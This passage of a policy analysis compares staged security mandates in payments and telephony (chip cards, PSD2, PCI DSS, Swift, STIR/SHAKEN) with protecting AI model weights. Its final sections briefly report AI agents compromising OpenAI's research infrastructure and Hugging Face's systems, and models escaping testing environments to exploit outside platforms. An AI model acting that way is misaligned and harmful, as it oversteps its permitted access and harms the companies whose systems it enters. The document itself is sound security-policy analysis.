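Visa reports that at merchants that had completed the upgrade, counterfeit losses in early 2019 were 87% lower than in the quarter before the shift, and that across all US merchants they were 62% lower. The 62% figure is the better measure because it includes fraud that moved from upgraded shops to shops with old terminals, which shows up as a reduction in the 87% figure.

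Hayashi's figures for debit cards are much less encouraging. She separates networks such as Visa and Mastercard, which traditionally asked customers to sign, from networks that grew out of cash machines and traditionally ask for a PIN. On the signature networks, counterfeit fraud cost 9.0 cents per $100 spent in person in 2015, 6.6 cents in 2017 and 9.1 cents in 2021. *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2026) reports a fall to 8.0 cents in 2023. On the PIN networks, counterfeit fraud fell from 3.2 cents in 2015 to 1.7 cents in 2021, then rose to 2.2 cents in 2023.

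These results don't necessarily contradict Visa's, which included credit cards and stop in early 2019, before any later rise in counterfeiting. But Visa's 62% reduction should not be read as permanent. Hayashi suspects that skimming explains part of the rise. A criminal can put a copied stripe on a card with a deliberately damaged chip, and when the chip doesn't respond, the terminal may fall back to the stripe. By 2022, terminals read the chip in nearly 90% of in-person payments on ordinary debit and credit cards, so stripe payments were rare, but criminals could still use them.

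The lack of a PIN seems to have mattered even more. On the Visa-type debit networks, losses from lost and stolen cards tripled from 1.6 cents per $100 in 2015 to 4.8 cents in 2023. These networks chose chips with signatures, then dropped the signature requirement in 2018. Visa's liability shift covered counterfeit cards, so a shop could avoid liability by installing a chip terminal that didn't require a PIN. In 2023, all in-person fraud on these networks cost 14.2 cents per $100, about twenty times the rate in the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbouring countries), though the European figure includes credit cards.

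The shift moved costs between companies. By 2021 merchants were losing 7.9 cents per $100 to in-person fraud on the Visa-type debit networks, while card-issuing banks were losing 4.3 cents. Cardholders lost 2.5 cents, and their losses rose again by 2023 even though total in-person fraud on those networks fell. Hayashi found no rule change that explains the increase. She suggests that customers may have reported fraud late or that banks may have become stricter about refunds.

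### Whether US fraud moved online

In the first year after the shift, card fraud seems to have moved from in-person to remote payments. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) found that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion.

Some of the rise came from growth in online shopping. The fraud rates in the same study imply that remote spending grew by about 11%, which would have added about $0.4 billion of fraud at the 2015 rate. The other $0.8 billion came from a rise in the fraud rate from 15.5 to 18.7 cents per $100. In-person fraud fell by almost the same amount, which is consistent with criminals moving online. But the two totals could match by chance, and Gerdes and colleagues warn against concluding much from two years of data. They also think that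 criminals were getting better at online fraud for other reasons.

A longer series of debit card data, however, suggests that the shift to chip cards did not drive large numbers of criminals online. The Kansas City Fed found that the remote fraud rate on Visa-type networks rose by more than 2 cents per $100 in the two years before the shift and by less than 2 cents in the two years after it. The two studies may differ because the first includes credit cards, which accounted for most card fraud by value.

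Many countries that adopted chips in the 2000s saw their remote fraud rates jump immediately afterwards. The Kansas City study gives two reasons why US debit cards were different. American criminals could still copy magnetic stripes and use stolen cards without a PIN, so they had less reason to switch to remote fraud. American companies also had good tools against online fraud by then, because they adopted chips a decade later, when online shopping was much bigger. Whether an upgrade displaces fraud therefore seems to depend on how completely it closes the old route and how well defended the next one is.

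Remote spending on the Visa-type debit networks grew from $360 billion in 2011 to $1.8 trillion in 2021. Losses on that spending would have grown fivefold even at a constant fraud rate, so rising online losses are very weak evidence about the effect of chips.

### Extra time for fuel pumps

The networks first gave fuel pumps until October 2017, two years longer than shops. In December 2016 Visa moved the date to 1 October 2020, as Krebs on Security (2016) reported. Visa's *U.S. Automated Fuel Dispenser EMV Liability Shift Delayed* attributes the delay to a lack of ready equipment. Visa later moved the date to 17 April 2021 because of the pandemic (Visa, 2020), which gave pumps five and a half years longer than shops.

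Visa defended the first delay by saying that pumps accounted for only about 1.3% of US payment fraud, Digital Transactions reported. This figure probably understates the danger, because a criminal who hides a skimmer in a pump can use the copied card elsewhere, where the fraud doesn't count as pump fraud. Pumps also became more attractive to criminals as other merchants upgraded. Visa warned station owners in *Don't delay! Start your fuel dispenser chip card acceptance implementation today!* (2017) that counterfeit fraud would migrate to them from merchants that accepted chip cards. The banks that issued the cards paid for most of the fraud, so station owners had less reason to hurry.

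To limit the damage, Visa created a monitoring programme that made the worst locations liable early. A location entered the programme if counterfeit fraud at its pumps reached $10,000 in a month and 0.2% of sales. It received a warning in the first month and had the next three months to improve. From the fifth month, banks could reclaim their losses. If fraud reached 2% of sales, banks could reclaim their losses immediately. A location that had not recovered after 12 months could lose the right to accept Visa cards.

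Oddly, the thresholds could move a location with pump sales below $500,000 a month straight from no liability to immediate liability, because $10,000 of fraud there was more than 2% of sales. A location with $9,000 of fraud stayed exempt, however small its sales. Even so, tying the exemption to measured fraud was better than exempting every pump until 2021, because it kept some pressure on the locations that criminals used most.

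### Strong customer authentication in Europe

To reduce online fraud, the European Union's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires strong customer authentication for most electronic payments that a customer starts. The customer must give at least two of three kinds of proof: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). For a remote payment, the authentication code must be tied to the amount and the recipient. A thief who intercepts the code can't use it to pay someone else, much as a code recorded from a chip can't be used for a second purchase.

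The EU published the detailed rules in March 2018, to apply from 14 September 2019. In June 2019 the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU's banking regulator, accepted that many online shops would not be ready and allowed national supervisors to give firms more time for online card payments. It later set 31 December 2020 as the end of this extension. Britain delayed enforcement until March 2022. The main difficulty was that the law applied to banks and payment companies, while much of the work fell to online shops, which had to change their payment pages. The regulator could therefore threaten only the banks and payment companies, even though the shops were causing the delay. Banks that enforced the rule on time would have had to refuse many of their customers' genuine purchases.

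The rules also allow permanent exemptions. Banks can skip the check for remote payments of up to €30, contactless payments of up to €50, fares and parking at unattended machines, repeated payments of the same amount, and payments to recipients the customer has marked as trusted. The small-payment exemptions have cumulative limits, so a thief can't avoid the check indefinitely by keeping purchases small.

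Another exemption covers payments that the bank or payment company judges to be low risk, up to a maximum amount that depends on its fraud record. For remote card payments, it can skip the check up to €100 if its fraud rate is no higher than 0.13%, up to €250 at 0.06%, and up to €500 at 0.01%. If its fraud rate stays above the threshold for two quarters in a row, it loses the exemption. Unlike the fuel pump delay, which mostly rewarded an industry for being behind, this exemption rewards companies for preventing fraud by any method that works.

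The measured results are good for the fraud that the rules address. The Paypers' *The ECB and EBA report reveals EUR 4.3 billion in fraud payments* reports that the EBA and the European Central Bank (ECB) found lower fraud rates for card payments with strong authentication than for those without it. Some of this apparent benefit may come from other differences between the payments, because those without strong authentication include small purchases that banks consider safe and cross-border purchases that the rules can't fully reach. Plenitude Consulting's *EBA and ECB Release Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) puts card fraud at 17 times the usual level in some cross-border cases.

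In its next joint report with the ECB, the EBA (2025) concluded that strong authentication still worked against the types of fraud that dominated when the law took effect. Total payment fraud nevertheless rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, though it stayed at about 0.002% of the value of all payments. Card fraud rose by only 4%, to €1.3 billion. Fraud by credit transfer, in which customers send money directly from their accounts, rose by 24% to €2.5 billion, according to A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report*. More criminals now persuade customers to make the payment themselves, which an identity check can't stop because the real customer is approving the payment on their own phone.

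The law firm also suggests that criminals may exploit the exemptions, since card fraud involves many more payments than other kinds of fraud. British figures show a similar pattern of many small thefts. Card losses in 2025 were 11% below their 2018 peak, but the number of cases was 44% higher, according to UK Finance figures reproduced by NoCash. Which?, a consumer organisation, counts 3.2 million cases of card-not-present fraud in 2025 and says that online checks deterred criminals only briefly. Losses were £423.5 million, or about £132 per case. That is well above the limit for small payments, so the small-payment exemption probably doesn't explain most of the fraud, although one case may include several payments. Criminals also trick customers into revealing their one-time codes, which defeats the check without any exemption.

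### PCI DSS and breaches at assessed firms

Chips and identity checks make stolen card data less useful. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is meant to stop criminals from stealing that data from businesses that store, process or transmit it. The card networks impose the standard through contracts. Large merchants usually need an outside assessment every year, while many smaller ones assess themselves with a questionnaire.

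Version 4.0, published in March 2022, had two deadlines. Firms could keep using the old version until 31 March 2024, and most of the new requirements remained optional until 31 March 2025. Many of the harder requirements had the later deadline. By then, firms had to require a second proof of identity from everyone entering the systems that hold card data, review security logs automatically, and keep track of every script on their payment pages, since criminals can insert a script that copies card numbers as customers type them. Splitting the deadline let firms start with changes to procedures while they bought or built new systems.

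In January 2025 the council that maintains the standard gave a last-minute exemption to merchants that outsource all card processing, removing the script requirements from their questionnaire. These merchants instead had to confirm that their sites were not vulnerable to script attacks. This spared small shops a difficult technical task, but a shop that can't monitor its scripts may not know whether its site is safe.

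Three years before the liability shift, Visa began using relief from PCI DSS to encourage US merchants to adopt chip terminals. From October 2012, according to Visa (2014), merchants that upgraded their terminals could skip the yearly validation assessment, though they still had to follow the standard. This left Visa with less evidence about whether merchants were protecting their stored data, which chip terminals do not secure.

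That evidence would have been useful, because many firms do not stay compliant. Verizon, a telecoms company that also assesses card security, checked organisations between their yearly validations. The share in full compliance fell from 55% in 2016 to 28% in 2019, then recovered to 43% in 2020. These are firms that Verizon worked with, not a random sample. The share is also low partly because a firm must meet every requirement to count as compliant. If a firm has 250 controls and each one works on 99.5% of days, independently of the others, all 250 will work together on only about 29% of days. The measure also does not distinguish a firm with one late software update from a firm with no working defences.

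Several firms lost card data soon after passing an assessment. Heartland, a US payment processor, passed in April 2008 and in January 2009 disclosed a breach that affected more than 100 million cards. The supermarket chain Hannaford received certification in February 2008 while intruders were still in its network. Target, a large retailer, passed in September 2013. About two months later, criminals entered through a contractor's account and stole 40 million card numbers.

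Visa said in 2009 that no breached company had turned out to be compliant at the time of its breach. Even if this is true, it is weak evidence that the standard works, because investigators who search a breached network for a failed control will almost always find one. Comparing breach rates at compliant and non-compliant firms of similar size would be more useful, but yearly certificates can't support that comparison when so many firms lapse between assessments. An assessor could also easily miss the problem exposed by the breach at Target, where monitoring software raised alerts during the attack but staff did not act on them in time.

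## What interbank and telephone networks add, and what carries over to AI

A shop with an old card terminal mainly exposes itself and its customers' banks to fraud. But on a network that carries messages between its members, one badly protected member can send forgeries that all the others accept as genuine. Both Swift, which banks use to send each other payment instructions, and the American telephone system had this problem. Both now require their members to have security controls, which they introduced in stages.

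### The theft from Bangladesh Bank

In February 2016 attackers tried to steal $951 million from the account of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Most of the payments failed (Fortune, 2016), but $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines. Prothom Alo's *Bangladesh Bank reserve heist* puts the full loss at $101 million. Bangladesh got back $20 million from Sri Lanka and about $14 million by other means, but only $68,000 through the Philippine bank that received the $81 million.

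The weak point was Bangladesh Bank's own systems. According to ISACA's *Lessons Learned From the Bangladesh Bank Heist*, the bank had four computers and four servers connected to Swift that nobody monitored, on a network that had no firewall and was open to the internet. The attackers recorded staff typing their passwords, then sent the New York Fed nearly three dozen payment requests that looked like the bank's own. BAE Systems' *Two bytes to $951m* (2016) describes malware, probably from the same attack, that tampered with the bank's copy of Swift's software and would have hidden the forged payments. BAE warned that attackers could adapt it to attack other banks.

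US prosecutors allege that this is roughly what happened. Their 2018 complaint, summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*, accuses a North Korean government hacking team of the theft, and of getting into several other banks between 2015 and 2018 and trying to steal at least $1 billion in all. These are accusations, not court findings. In November 2026, police in Dhaka missed the deadline for their own report for the hundredth time, according to the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24 (2026).

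### How Swift tightened its rules

Without waiting for the investigators, Swift first urged its customers to check their own systems, Fortune reported, and in April 2016 it issued a software update to help them spot inconsistencies in their records. It then set up the Customer Security Programme and published its controls in March 2017, about a year after the theft. There were 16 mandatory controls and 11 advisory ones, according to KPMG's *SWIFT Customer Security Programme* (2017). In *Reinforcing the security of the global banking system*, Swift says it chose the mandatory controls to set "a realistic goal for near-term, tangible security gains".

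The first deadline was also modest. By 31 December 2017, customers had to attest to their security but did not yet have to comply fully, according to Euromoney. Swift later required them to confirm full compliance with the mandatory controls at least once a year. Figures from KPMG, Swift and the consultancy Elevate Consult show that it has also lengthened the list of mandatory controls.

| Version of the rules | Mandatory controls | Advisory controls |
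|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 16 | 11 |
| 2019 | 19 | 10 |
| 2025 | 25 | 7 |
| 2026 | 26 | 6 |

The mandatory list grew by ten while the total grew by only five, which suggests that about half of the new mandatory controls were previously advisory. The latest to become mandatory covers data passing between a bank's back office and its Swift systems. Keyfactor's *SWIFT Customer Security Controls Framework* lists it as advisory until the 2026 version. Swift published that version in July 2025 and gave customers until the end of 2026 to attest to it, about 17 months' notice after years in which the control was only advisory. Deloitte describes how the rules now also cover software that connects to the protected zone around a bank's Swift systems. Because the requirements expand in these ways, a bank that passed last year can fail this year even if its systems haven't changed.

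Swift relies heavily on other organisations to enforce its rules. The banks a customer deals with and its financial supervisor can see its compliance status. Swift reserves the right to report customers that have no valid attestation, do not meet a mandatory control or connect through a non-compliant service provider. New customers must attest before they start using the network.

For the first few years, Swift customers only had to attest to their own compliance. Since 2021 they have also needed an independent assessment, which a bank's own risk or audit department may carry out. Swift stresses that the assessment is not an audit.

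Swift made its rules much stricter while participation stayed about the same. It reported that 89% of customers attested by the first deadline. According to Swift's *Cybersecurity is a community effort* (2022), 91% attested for the 2019 version and 89% in 2021. More than 94% of those who attested in 2021, or at least about 84% of all customers, also had the new assessment.

It is harder to say whether thefts fell. The attempts that US prosecutors describe continued into 2018, after the first deadline, and attestation rates don't measure losses. Traffic is also a poor guide to risk. Swift says the customers who attested send over 99% of its traffic, but the Bangladesh Bank attackers needed fewer than three dozen messages on a network that carried about 28 million a day in 2017. If 11% of a network's 10,000 members have not attested, a thief has 1,100 banks to try and needs only one with a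 large account.

### Signing telephone calls

Illegal robocallers, who place automated calls, often fake the number that appears on the recipient's phone. STIR/SHAKEN, a set of technical standards, makes this harder by having phone companies sign calls. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal from the US communications regulator, the FCC, explains that the company putting a call on the network attaches a signed record of the caller's number and a grade from A to C. An A means the company claims to know who the customer is and that they have the right to use the number. The company at the other end checks the signature and can use the result to decide whether to block or label the call. The system works only on networks that use internet technology.

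Congress ordered phone companies to introduce the system by 30 June 2021. The FCC gave those with 100,000 lines or fewer two more years because of the cost and their small number of subscribers (Fierce Wireless, *FCC pushes up STIR/SHAKEN deadline for small voice providers*). In December 2021, the FCC cut that extension to one year for small companies that had no lines of their own, which mostly sell calling over other companies' internet connections. It also gave only 90 days to any small company that it suspected of originating illegal calls and that failed to deal with them.

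The FCC's evidence in *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (Federal Register, 2022) includes figures from TNS, a company that sells call analysis. TNS reported that the six largest carriers originated 11% of high-risk calls in 2019, 6% in 2020 and 4% in the first half of 2021. It concluded that the extension had probably increased unwanted internet calls.

The figures support a weaker conclusion, that smaller carriers were the main source of these calls all along, though some calls may have moved to them as large carriers began signing early. Smaller carriers already originated 89% of the calls in 2019, before the FCC had granted any extension, and the last figure covers a period that ended on the day of the large carriers' deadline. The percentages also don't show whether the number of calls rose.

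The FCC had better reasons for its choice of companies. Investigators seldom traced illegal calls to companies with their own lines, and small rural companies tend to know their customers. The companies without lines, which lost a year, were also better prepared. About 32% of them had fully introduced the system, compared with 12% of the rest. Consumer groups objected that some innocent companies would lose time too. The FCC accepted this drawback because it could identify companies without lines from forms that most companies already filed, whereas a finer test would have required new paperwork and caused more delay.

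By December 2025 only two hardship extensions remained, according to the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025). One is for companies that can't obtain the credential needed for signing, which 105 companies claimed in their filings, about 1% of all filings. The other is for small satellite services.

A much larger gap comes from old equipment, which the law exempts as long as it stays in use. A call can lose its signature when it crosses an older network. TNS found that 85% of traffic between the largest carriers was signed in 2025, but only 17.5% of traffic between smaller ones. TNS had earlier reported that the smaller carriers' share fell by nearly a quarter in 2024, after their extensions had ended. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* reports that 44.4% of calls arrived with a signature, four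 and a half years after the main deadline.

Many of the signatures are also misleading. The FCC cites figures showing that the ten companies that TransNexus considers the biggest sources of robocalls gave 89.4% of their calls an A. Each company grades its own customers' calls, and a company that earns money from every call has little reason to be strict.

Removing bad companies has proved difficult. Phone companies may accept calls only from companies registered in an FCC database, and in December 2024 the FCC ordered the removal of more than 2,000 registrations. STI-GA (2026), the industry body that governs the signing system, found only 52 possible matches between those registrations and its members. By the end of 2025, seven companies had lost their signing credentials as a result of the order. Some of the others had a second registration, and some quickly filed a new one. The system's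 Policy Administrator, a separate body that issues the credentials, revoked 99 companies' credentials for unpaid fees that year, and 40 later paid and returned.

An order requiring companies to sign calls with their own certificates rather than someone else's brought in more companies. More than 550 joined in 2025, up from just over 100 the year before. In May 2026 the FCC proposed to repeal the remaining extensions and to make each company investigate the companies whose calls it carries. It cited an analysis in which 25 carriers accounted for 80% of illegal calls. Cutting off a few of them could therefore have a large effect if they couldn't return under new names.

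### Lessons that probably carry over

Early deadlines work when a company loses something by missing them. Nine out of ten Swift customers attested by the first deadline, and the number of American shops that accepted chip cards grew more than ninefold in the four years after the liability shift. These figures measure adoption in other industries, so applying them to AI is an analogy. It is a fairly safe one, because chips and buildings take so long to produce that a developer can't wait to start until they are needed.

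Swift's seventeen-month timetable would suit AI less well. It is too short for constructing a shielded building and far too long for an access rule that a developer can introduce in weeks. OpenAI's models went from High cyber capability to possibly Critical in about six months. An AI programme therefore needs long deadlines for construction and hardware, and much shorter ones for everything else.

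Turning advice into requirements should also carry over, at least for the lower security levels. RAND's lists and the SL5 draft already work as advisory lists, but they have no date on which particular items become compulsory, and nobody with the authority to set one. Swift's record shows that a programme can keep adding requirements while about 90% of members continue to attest. But Swift's controls resemble those in other established standards, and a bank can buy most of what it needs to meet them. Some SL5 controls depend on accelerators that don't exist yet, so setting a deadline would not be enough to get them installed.

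The evidence is strongest that attackers move to weaker targets. After Britain adopted chip cards, criminals used copied magnetic stripes abroad. The telephone figures show the original shift less clearly, but the FCC (2025) said in December that robocallers were using internet calling companies to get around its protections. Distillers also switch to another AI provider when one blocks them.

How far this applies to weight theft depends on what the thief wants. A state that wants a good model quickly may choose the least protected of several similar ones. But one that wants to sabotage a particular company's training run, or steal a model far ahead of the rest, has no other target and will keep trying. Nobody has measured how weight thieves choose their targets.

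A determined thief can look for a weaker way into the same company. The attackers in the Bangladesh case took over a member's terminals and then used the network in the normal way. For an AI developer, the equivalent weak points are a cloud provider that hosts a copy of the weights, a contractor with an account, and an old cluster that staff have half forgotten.

Exemptions for small organisations are therefore riskier in AI than they look. The FCC first gave smaller telephone providers extra time to comply, then shortened it for some types of provider. For AI, the best basis for an exemption is what an organisation holds. A company with 20 staff and a full copy of a leading model's weights needs the same protection as the developer, while a large company that only uses the model through an API does not. This is because a theft of weights cannot be undone, so the conclusion would hold even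 if the telephone evidence were weaker.

Showing partners each other's security status is promising but unproven. A developer that rents computing capacity could ask each host for an up-to-date record of its controls and refuse to place weights with one that falls short. A record shared privately could also include details too sensitive to publish. Anthropic redacted the caveats on six of its ten controls, presumably to avoid helping attackers, but it could show them to a cloud partner or a government customer. Swift has published how many customers attest, but that figure doesn't show how often a bank refuses to deal with another because of its status. The telephone grades are also a warning that a partner relying on someone else's word needs some way to check it.

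### Where the comparison breaks down

Payment companies can adjust their defences by watching their losses, because fraud is frequent and easy to count. Visa measured a 62% fall in counterfeit fraud within four years, and European banks lose an exemption when their fraud rate rises above a set figure.

| Type of loss | How often it happens | Whether the victim notices | Whether anyone can undo it |
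|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | Millions of cases a year in Britain alone | Usually | Mostly, through refunds |
| Theft through a bank's Swift terminal | Rarely | Yes, once the money is missing | Partly, about a third in Bangladesh |
| Distillation | All the time | Often, by comparing accounts | No, but the provider can cut it short |
| Theft of weights | No confirmed public case by December 2025 | Possibly never | No |

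Suppose five developers each face a 4% chance of losing their weights in any year, and an upgrade halves it. Over ten years, the chance that none suffers a theft is about 13% without the upgrade and 36% with it. A decade without a theft would be only weak evidence that the upgrade worked, and by then the models and the attackers would have changed a great deal. The calculation also assumes that developers notice every theft. If they don't, a company with poor monitoring will report fewer losses than one with good monitoring and will seem safer.

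Developers therefore can't use losses to decide how to protect weights. They can use them to decide how to prevent distillation, because a provider can count the accounts it catches and estimate how much data they collected. If Anthropic's new safeguards cut that amount by 90% or more, it can keep the ones that work and drop the rest, much as a card network would. A developer that uses the same method for its weights will conclude from years without a detected theft that it has spent too much.

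Refunds and insurance don't carry over either. A bank that repays a customer for a stolen $400 has repaired most of the harm. An insurer could compensate a developer for its training costs, but the thief would still have the model. The Bangladesh theft is a better guide to weight theft than card fraud is. It was rare, large and possibly the work of a state, and the thieves got in through a weak endpoint. Swift responded with a fixed list of controls, which it could choose without a fraud rate. But Swift acted only after a large public loss, and AI developers may never get such a clear signal.

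The other big difference is that AI has no common network. A bank that wants to join Swift has to attest first, and a phone company that loses its registration can't lawfully pass its calls to others. An AI developer can train a model and sell access to it without joining anything. Cloud companies are the nearest substitute, since they could refuse to host weights for a developer with poor security. But they would be turning away some of their biggest customers, and Google both rents out capacity and develops its own models. Anthropic is also building more data centres of its own, where a cloud company's rules would not apply.

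This difference is real but easy to exaggerate. Swift's advertised sanction is to report a customer to its supervisor, so much of the pressure comes from regulators who already have power over banks. The FCC tried exclusion, but only seven companies lost their signing credentials within a year. AI developers could do without a network operator if a regulator could demand the same evidence from all of them and stop any company that failed to provide it. Resellers that pass requests to AI models are closer to the telephone case, because AI providers can cut them off directly. The FCC has proposed that phone companies investigate whose calls they carry. This would be easy to adapt into a rule about resellers' customers, but it hasn't been adopted, so there is no evidence from it yet on whether such a rule works.

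## Who is responsible for which control

No industry network requires AI developers and their partners to meet a common security standard, so responsibility for each control depends on contracts, laws and commercial interest. Six kinds of party share responsibility: the developer, the cloud or data-centre operator that houses its machines, the chip maker, contractors and outside testers, API customers, and governments.

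### Who installs, pays, checks and loses

The table gives a typical division of the main controls. Contracts vary, and companies rarely publish them.

| Control | Who installs it | Who pays | Who can check it | Who bears the loss if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access rules and second approvals for weights | Developer | Developer | Developer, and outsiders it lets in | Developer and the public |
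| Guards and vetted technicians at a rented site | Data-centre operator | Developer, through its rent | Operator, and the developer if its contract allows | Developer and the public |
| Encryption and attestation in chips | Chip maker | Whoever buys the chips | Chip maker and a few specialist researchers | Developer and the public |
| Secure accounts and test systems outside the developer | Contractor or tester | Contractor or tester, partly from its fees | Contractor or tester, and the developer if it asks | Developer, the public and any company that an escaped model attacks |
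| Detection of distillation | Developer, and cloud companies that resell the model | Developer and resellers | Each company, for its own accounts | Mostly the developer |
| Safe storage of API keys | API customer | API customer | Customer, while the developer sees only unusual use | Customer and developer |
| Warnings about foreign spies | Government | Taxpayers | Government | Developer and the public |

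The biggest gap is that the companies that build protections lose less than others do when those protections fail. A data-centre operator whose technician helps a thief may lose a customer and some of its reputation, but the developer loses the model. The developer has more reason to worry about the technician, but it can't watch him at work, and it can't inspect the circuits of the chips it buys. The public could lose the most from a stolen model, but it can check almost none of the protections.

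Outside assessors could check some of this on the public's behalf, but for now the developer decides which of its controls they can see. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four research organisations would work as "embedded assessors". According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

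The developer and the operator can also both overlook a copy of the weights. The developer inventories the storage it manages, and the operator inventories the machines it owns. If a server fails and the operator sends the disks away for disposal, each company may assume the other has erased them.

### The shared responsibility model

Cloud companies usually divide security work under the shared responsibility model, in which the cloud company secures what it runs and the customer secures what it puts there. Amazon calls these security "of" the cloud and security "in" the cloud. A customer that rents a virtual machine relies on Amazon to secure the building, the hardware and the software that separates one customer from another. The customer has to update the machine's operating system, set its firewall and decide who can log in. For a finished service such as email, the cloud company secures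 nearly everything except the customer's accounts and data.

The division works well when each side can fix its own mistakes. In 2019 an intruder got through a firewall that the American bank Capital One had misconfigured and took the details of about 100 million people from the bank's data in Amazon's cloud. A US regulator fined the bank $80 million. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes a similar division in law, under which governments would require developers, the companies that host models, the companies that build products on them, and users to secure the systems they each control. The division is harder to apply to systems that two companies control together.

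When a developer keeps model weights on rented machines, the cloud company is usually responsible for securing the building and the hardware. This suits an ordinary business, because a foreign agency is unlikely to bribe a technician to attach a recording device to its server. A leading AI developer has to expect such an attempt. The usual division therefore makes the cloud company responsible for stopping a state's physical attack, even though the developer has more to lose from one. The developer can change this by contract, for example by renting a locked area that technicians may enter only with one of the developer's staff, but it will pay more and repairs will take longer.

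The model also divides responsibility between only two parties, the cloud company and its customers. Neither could repair the memory encryption that researchers broke in 2025, because only the chip makers can change the circuits.

Responsibility is also harder to divide when a cloud company resells access to a developer's model, because the cloud company may hold the customers' names, payment details and prompts. Customers often have good reasons to want their prompts kept from the developer. But the developer can't find a distillation network without comparing accounts, and the cloud company has less reason to look for one because it earns money from every request. The two companies could agree that the cloud company will compare the accounts and report only suspicious groups, which would protect most customers' privacy and still warn the developer.

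Finally, in the shared responsibility model, whatever the customer runs is something to protect. But an AI agent may attack the machines around it, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. Cloud companies have long defended themselves against malicious customers, and they now also have to consider honest customers who don't know that their own software is attacking the cloud provider.

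### Why a party that bears little of the loss spends too little

Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore argued in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) that systems often fail because the people who could protect them don't bear the losses. In one of their examples, cash machine fraud, American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while British customers had to prove that the bank was wrong. British banks grew careless and fraud spread. The remedy is to place liability with whoever can best reduce the risk, as card networks later did when they made shops with old terminals liable.

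An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A data-centre operator hosts a model whose theft would cause $1 billion in total losses. The operator would bear 10% of the losses, the developer 40% and the public 50%. The operator can choose among three levels of security.

| Operator's yearly spending | Yearly chance of theft | Expected loss to everyone | Operator's spending plus its share of the loss | Spending plus everyone's loss |
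|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 4% | $40 million | $4 million | $40 million |
| $1 million | 2% | $20 million | $3 million | $21 million |
| $4 million | 1% | $10 million | $5 million | $14 million |

Raising the operator's spending from $1 million to $4 million a year would prevent $10 million of expected annual loss, leaving everyone together $7 million a year better off. But the operator itself does best by spending $1 million, and it would choose the higher level on its own only if it bore more than 30% of the loss.

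The developer can close this gap by paying the operator. The better security leaves the operator $2 million a year worse off and saves the developer $4 million, so the developer could cover the operator's loss and still gain. This works only if the developer can confirm that the operator provided the better security. If it can't, the operator can take the money and keep the cheaper guards, and a developer that suspects this won't pay.

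A payment from the developer to the operator won't secure the better level of security if too much of the loss falls on other people. If that level cost $7 million instead of $4 million, the operator would need $5 million in compensation, and the developer would offer at most $4 million. The companies would not buy it, although it would leave everyone together $4 million better off. This is probably true of much of SL5, and it explains why Ladish and Nevo expect companies not to reach SL5 without public money or a legal duty.

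The right remedy also depends on how the parties' efforts combine. The economist Hal Varian compared the possible cases in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004). The table applies these cases to three parties whose efforts are 8, 6 and 1 on some scale.

| What security depends on | Resulting security | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 8 + 6 + 1 = 15 | Finding flaws in software that all developers use |
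| The weakest party | The smallest, 1 | Copies of one model at several hosts |
| The strongest party | The largest, 8 | Designing a chip that resists tampering |

In Varian's simplest model, when security depends on the parties' total effort, the one with the most to gain per dollar spent does all the work and the others free-ride. A developer that finds a flaw in a widely used inference server also protects its rivals, so each developer has a reason to leave the search to others.

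When security depends on the weakest party, the party with the least to gain per dollar sets the level for everyone, because the others gain nothing by doing more. If a thief can take the same weights from any of three hosts, they will choose the one with an effort of 1, so raising the best host from 8 to 10 achieves nothing. A developer should spend its next dollar on the worst host, even though that means improving another company's building. Varian also found that adding parties makes this kind of system less reliable but makes a total-effort system more reliable. Anthropic's growing number of computing suppliers therefore increases its risk unless the newest supplier is as secure as the others.

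Where the outcome depends on the strongest party's effort, one success is enough for everyone, so each party may wait for another to pay. As a partial solution, *Closing the AI Security Gap* urges leading AI companies and the people who have grown rich from them to fund security research, such as work on tools that check supply chains automatically, and to publish the results openly where this is safe. The companies can afford it, since investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. But a company that gives away a design keeps only part of the benefit, so public funding makes the most sense for this kind of work.

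Liability is harder to use for stolen weights than for copied payment cards. A bank knows which terminal accepted a copied card, but a developer may never learn whether stolen weights left through its own network, a host or a contractor. Even a successful lawsuit might recover little, because many hosts and most contractors couldn't pay for a loss of $1 billion. A contract or law can avoid some of these difficulties by penalising failures that an inspector can see, such as an unguarded door or a shared password, even if nothing has been stolen.

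### Failures at contractors and outside testers

Contractors and testers often have valuable access and small security budgets. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the contractor breach that exposed Mythos Preview in April 2026 happened on the day Anthropic launched the model's limited release. Anthropic traces the breach to the contractors and the platform they exploited, but Anthropic decided what a contractor's key could access and how closely to monitor its use. Anthropic's own mistakes caused two leaks the month before. It misconfigured its website software, which revealed the model's existence early, and it accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code.

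Tests have caused a more alarming kind of failure. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), a state announcement published in Random Lengths News, refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited flaws on outside platforms. Some of the year's incidents happened in evaluations run by outside organizations, where misconfigured test systems let models from several developers enter real companies' systems. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI ran the tests itself.

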